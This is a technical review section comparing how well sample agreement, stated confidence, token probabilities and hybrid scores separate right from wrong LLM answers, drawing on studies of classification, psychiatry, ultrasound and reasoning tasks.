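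The check detects a shared error only when both models contradict themselves, so it misses consistent misreadings. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The check reveals those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't share a contradiction. After correcting for the tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, and finding the rest required labelled claims.

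## Whether agreement beats cheaper confidence signals

An agreement score over ten samples costs about ten times as much as a single label. It is worth paying for only if it separates right from wrong answers better than cheaper signals do. There are three main rivals:

- stated confidence: the model gives a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with its label
- label probability: the probability that the model gave to the label's tokens when it wrote them
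- P(True): a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of the token "True"

Stated confidence needs only the model's text output and adds a few tokens to a call the team is already making. Label probability adds no tokens and P(True) adds one short call, but both need token probabilities, which many providers withhold. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that none of 19 model APIs, including those for GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini models, returned usable token probabilities. Ding could read them from gpt-4.1-mini, so access depends on the model.

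The quality of stated confidence varies widely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. By contrast, the best of the 19 models, a recent Claude, had a median ECE of 0.066 on 18 text-classification tasks.

How well label probability works as a confidence score depends on the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The answer's probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70 on the same answers, which was better than label probability after the bare question but worse than it after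 the original prompt. A team that uses label probability should therefore measure it with the prompt that produced the label.

### Four classification datasets

Merdjanovska and colleagues made the most direct comparison for classification. They used 872 film-review texts with two sentiment labels, 2,210 with five, 6,000 questions to sort into ten topics, and 8,604 pairs of a shopping query and a product to sort into four kinds of match. They measured token use relative to a prompt that returns only the label. The table shows results without reasoning, averaged over the four datasets, and token use for Qwen3-32B.

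| Signal | Cost | Qwen3-32B AUROC | Qwen3-32B ECE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet AUROC | Claude 3.7 Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, four samples | 4.0 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.579 | 0.266 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.691 | 0.184 |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 2.3 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.710 | 0.131 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 6.8 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.187 |
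| Label probability | 1.0 | 0.623 | 0.283 | not available | not available |

Agreement had the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE with both models, and it cost more than twice as much as asking the model once to state its confidence. Calibrating on labelled items could lower the ECE but could not improve the AUROC. For example, an AUROC of 0.57 would result if 93% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones were unanimous, which would leave most errors in the highest-confidence bin.

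Asking for the two likeliest labels, each with its own confidence, gave the best AUROC and still took only one call.

### Why straight lines favour a coarse score

Merdjanovska and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of items rejected, which is the curve's average height. Agreement ranked first when straight lines connected the real thresholds on the curve but last when steps connected them, as the first section described.

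The coarsest possible score gives every item the same confidence. Its curve has only one measured point, the accuracy with nothing rejected, which averaged about 65% for Qwen3-32B. Step interpolation keeps the curve at that height and gives an area of 0.65, the same as random rejection. A straight line from that point to the conventional end point of 100% accuracy gives an area of about 0.83. This is higher than the area for any of the five signals in the comparison, even though a constant score can't distinguish errors from correct answers.

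Of the five signals, agreement over four samples is the closest to a constant score, so joining the points on the curve with straight lines inflated its area the most. Label probability takes so many different values that its area was 0.723 with or without the straight lines. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removing the straight lines lowered agreement's area from 0.814 to 0.703 and moved it from first to last of four signals.

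Stated confidence is coarse too. Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on the two-label reviews, and more than half the reviews got a 95. Rejecting the 205 reviews with the lowest confidence left 667, with 97.9% accuracy. The next threshold rejected 345 and raised accuracy to 98.7%. A team with a 98% target would have to reject the extra 140 reviews, although one fewer error among the 667 would have met it.

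Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probabilities of the digits in the stated number to get finer confidence values. Suppose the model writes 95, but gives the first digit a 0.8 probability of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second a 0.7 probability of being 5 and 0.3 of being 0. The tens contribute 88 on average and the units 3.5, for a confidence of 91.5. On the two-label reviews, the method raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630 and the average area from 0.713 to 0.736, without extra model calls. The AUROC hardly changed (0.661 to 0.670), so most of the gain probably came from the extra thresholds. The method can't be used where the model returns only text, without token probabilities.

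### Whether four samples were too few

Merdjanovska and colleagues chose four samples because earlier work had found that the benefit of sampling levels off quickly, but they acknowledge that the best number may vary. When a model answers at temperature 1 without reasoning, the share of samples that give a label approaches the label's probability as the number of samples grows. In that case, four samples give a noisy estimate of a probability that one call could return directly.

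Unlimited samples would therefore probably have raised agreement's AUROC with Qwen3-32B from 0.573 to around 0.623, label probability's figure, which is still below the 0.661 for stated confidence. Agreement's area would have risen to around 0.723, slightly above stated confidence's. Label probability only approximates agreement over unlimited samples, partly because some labels have several tokens and the researchers averaged over them. Still, these estimates suggest that the small K explains agreement's last place by area better than it explains the gap in AUROC.

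When a model reasons before answering, its label probability no longer tracks agreement across samples. Once a chain of reasoning has settled on a label, the model may write that label with near certainty, even if another chain would have led to a different one. *CLSGen* (2026) lists the failure to reflect the full reasoning process among the weaknesses of token probabilities. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B lowered the AUROC of label probability to 0.529, barely above chance, and raised that of agreement to 0.622. Stated confidence still had the highest AUROC, at 0.659. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning made little difference to agreement (0.569), and stated confidence scored 0.707.

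Repeated runs can be much more informative than token probability when a model takes many steps before answering. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) had a model question 551 simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. The similarity of the diagnoses from five runs had an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.747 for the token probability of the diagnosis. When the researchers withheld the patients' histories, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%. Similarity also fell sharply, but token probability fell only slightly. The similarity score compares the wording of free-text diagnoses, so it can take more values than a vote over fixed labels. Computing it used about five times as many tokens as a single run.

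### Fifty science questions

Ding compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 of the four-option science questions, using gpt-4.1-mini. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings, so it was not a low-compute signal here. The second column gives each signal's correlation with whether the majority answer was right. The third gives the average error rate as one accepts answers from most to least confident, so lower is better.

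| Signal | Correlation | Average error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of the signals' ranks | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

A different confidence signal does best on each measure, and all the differences are uncertain. The interval for agreement's correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.57, and the one for stated confidence from −0.10 to 0.49. Ding could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions. Those 39 were a favourable subset, so the error rate of 0.30 isn't comparable with the others. On competition maths, only three of 50 questions produced a readable confidence score.

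The low ECE of the combined score is probably a coincidence. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, and gpt-4.1-mini gets about half of these questions right. On a task with 90% accuracy, the same method would have an ECE of at least 0.4.

### Psychiatry exam questions

Agreement did far better in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Hanss, Sarma and colleagues, 2025). Three older OpenAI models answered 150 five-option questions ten times each. Hanss and colleagues correlated how unevenly each question's ten answers were spread over the options with whether the first answer was right.

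| Model | First answers right | Correlation for consistency | Correlation for stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.59 | −0.08 |

These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives 0.34 for GPT-3.5's consistency and describes its weak positive correlation with stated confidence as negative.

GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. Its unanimous answers were therefore right about 95% of the time, and its first answers to the other questions were right about 41% of the time. A confidence score based only on whether all ten answers agreed would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

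Hanss and colleagues put stated confidence at a disadvantage by asking for it before the model had answered, so the model was predicting how it would do on the question rather than judging a particular answer. GPT-4 rated its confidence below 20 on 65% of the questions it got right and 63% of those it got wrong. GPT-4o rated its confidence above 70 on every question. Asking for confidence in a finished answer might have worked better.

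The consistency measure is also unusual because the answers were not independent samples. From the second attempt on, the researchers listed the model's previous answers in the prompt to produce more variation within ten attempts. The list may have made a model more likely to repeat an answer or to switch. The questions had also been online since 2020, so GPT-4 may have memorized some of the answers, which would raise the correlation.

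### Ultrasound cases and a hybrid score

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 94 five-option quiz cases in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They drew 20 outputs per case at temperature 1, each with a stated confidence. The last four columns give AUROCs.

| Model | Majority answers right | Agreement | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Hybrid |
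|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.790 | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.668 | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.629 |

Agreement clearly beat a single stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro. For the other three models, the differences were well within the margin of error of about ±0.1. With GPT-5, one output gave nearly as good a ranking as 20, using about 6,300 tokens per case instead of 128,000. The comparison is slightly uneven because Han and colleagues checked the first stated confidence against the first answer, but agreement against the majority answer. They found that about ten outputs per case were enough for stable results.

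The hybrid, called the Top Weighted Score, multiplies each option's share of the outputs by the average confidence stated for it, and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 outputs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, and eight choose B with 90%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48 and B scores 0.4 × 90 = 36, so the case gets a confidence of 48%.

This hybrid had a higher AUROC than agreement in all four models, by 0.01 to 0.05. Han and colleagues emphasize that it was the only signal significantly better than chance in every model. That claim depends on GPT-4o, where the hybrid's interval (0.51 to 0.75) only just excludes the chance level of 0.5 and overlaps heavily with agreement's (0.46 to 0.69). They devised the hybrid score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

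The hybrid improved calibration more visibly, reducing GPT-5's ECE to 0.098, from 0.206 with agreement alone. Much of this improvement could come from multiplying by stated confidence, which lowers the scores. If a model always stated 80%, the hybrid would multiply every agreement score by 0.8. This would make an overconfident model appear better calibrated without changing the order of the cases.

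### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the number of samples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how each signal improves with more samples, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice. The table shows average AUROCs, with law also listed separately from the other humanities. "Both" is the plain average of the agreement score and the mean confidence stated for the majority answer.

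| Signal | Maths | Science | Humanities | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 | 0.614 |
| Agreement, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

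Outside law, agreement needed up to eight samples to beat a single stated confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues stopped at four samples, while Han and colleagues drew 20, so part of the disagreement between their results is expected. Averaging stated confidence over several samples also improves it. With eight samples for each method, stated confidence still beat agreement in all three broad areas, though not in law (0.594).

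Another reason is the task. Agreement was a good signal on the psychiatry questions, where GPT-4o answered 87% correctly, and a poor one on the ultrasound cases, where it answered less than half correctly. It still gave the same answer repeatedly on most ultrasound cases, so many of its errors had high agreement scores. The two studies sampled differently, but the contrast suggests agreement works better when a model answers most questions correctly and gives varying answers to the rest.

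Accuracy alone doesn't explain the weak result on the classification datasets, because Qwen3-32B's 65% was close to GPT-5's 68% on ultrasound. The kind of error may matter more. A model that doesn't know a medical fact has to choose among the options, and its choice can vary from sample to sample. When it rates a review "positive" and the annotators chose "very positive", it may consistently draw the line in a different place than they do, so every sample would repeat the error. None of these studies tests this explanation.

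The choice of metric also matters, especially when comparing models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right a share a of the time, its ECE is q − a whenever it is overconfident. A more accurate model then gets a lower ECE even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the ultrasound study, agreement had an ECE of 0.168 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.413 for GPT-4o. That difference of 0.245 is close to the 0.255 difference in the models' accuracies, so accuracy accounts for essentially the whole gap. Comparing two signals on the same model's answers avoids this problem.

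### When combining signals helps

Del and colleagues found that combining agreement between two samples with their stated confidences beat using either signal alone with eight samples, in all three broad areas. The exact weight given to each signal hardly mattered. The gain was largest in maths and with few samples, where the two signals ranked the questions most differently.

For classification, a second signal helps mainly by breaking ties. In the invented example of 1,000 items, 765 right answers and 85 wrong ones are unanimous, so agreement can't rank the right answer above the wrong one in any of the 65,025 pairs they form. Suppose stated confidence ranks the right answer higher in 70% of those pairs, instead of the 50% expected by chance. If the team uses stated confidence only to order the unanimous items, the AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.74. The team can also set thresholds among the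 unanimous items, which labelling more items would not make possible.

Combining agreement with stated confidence works only if stated confidence is informative for the task. On law questions, stated confidence was a weak signal, and combining it with agreement across two samples did slightly worse than agreement across eight samples alone. Adding it to all eight samples raised the AUROC by only 0.013, compared with 0.065 in science. For press-release headlines, requiring both unanimity and full stated confidence improved the labels but left many more headlines unresolved.

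A team can test whether adding stated confidence to agreement helps by asking for a confidence with every sample it already draws. It can take the labelled items with unanimous answers and compare the error rates of those with higher and lower stated confidence. If the rates are about the same, the stated confidence isn't worth using. If they differ clearly, the team may also be able to draw fewer samples, because one or two calls with a stated confidence could rank the items as well as five or ten without one.
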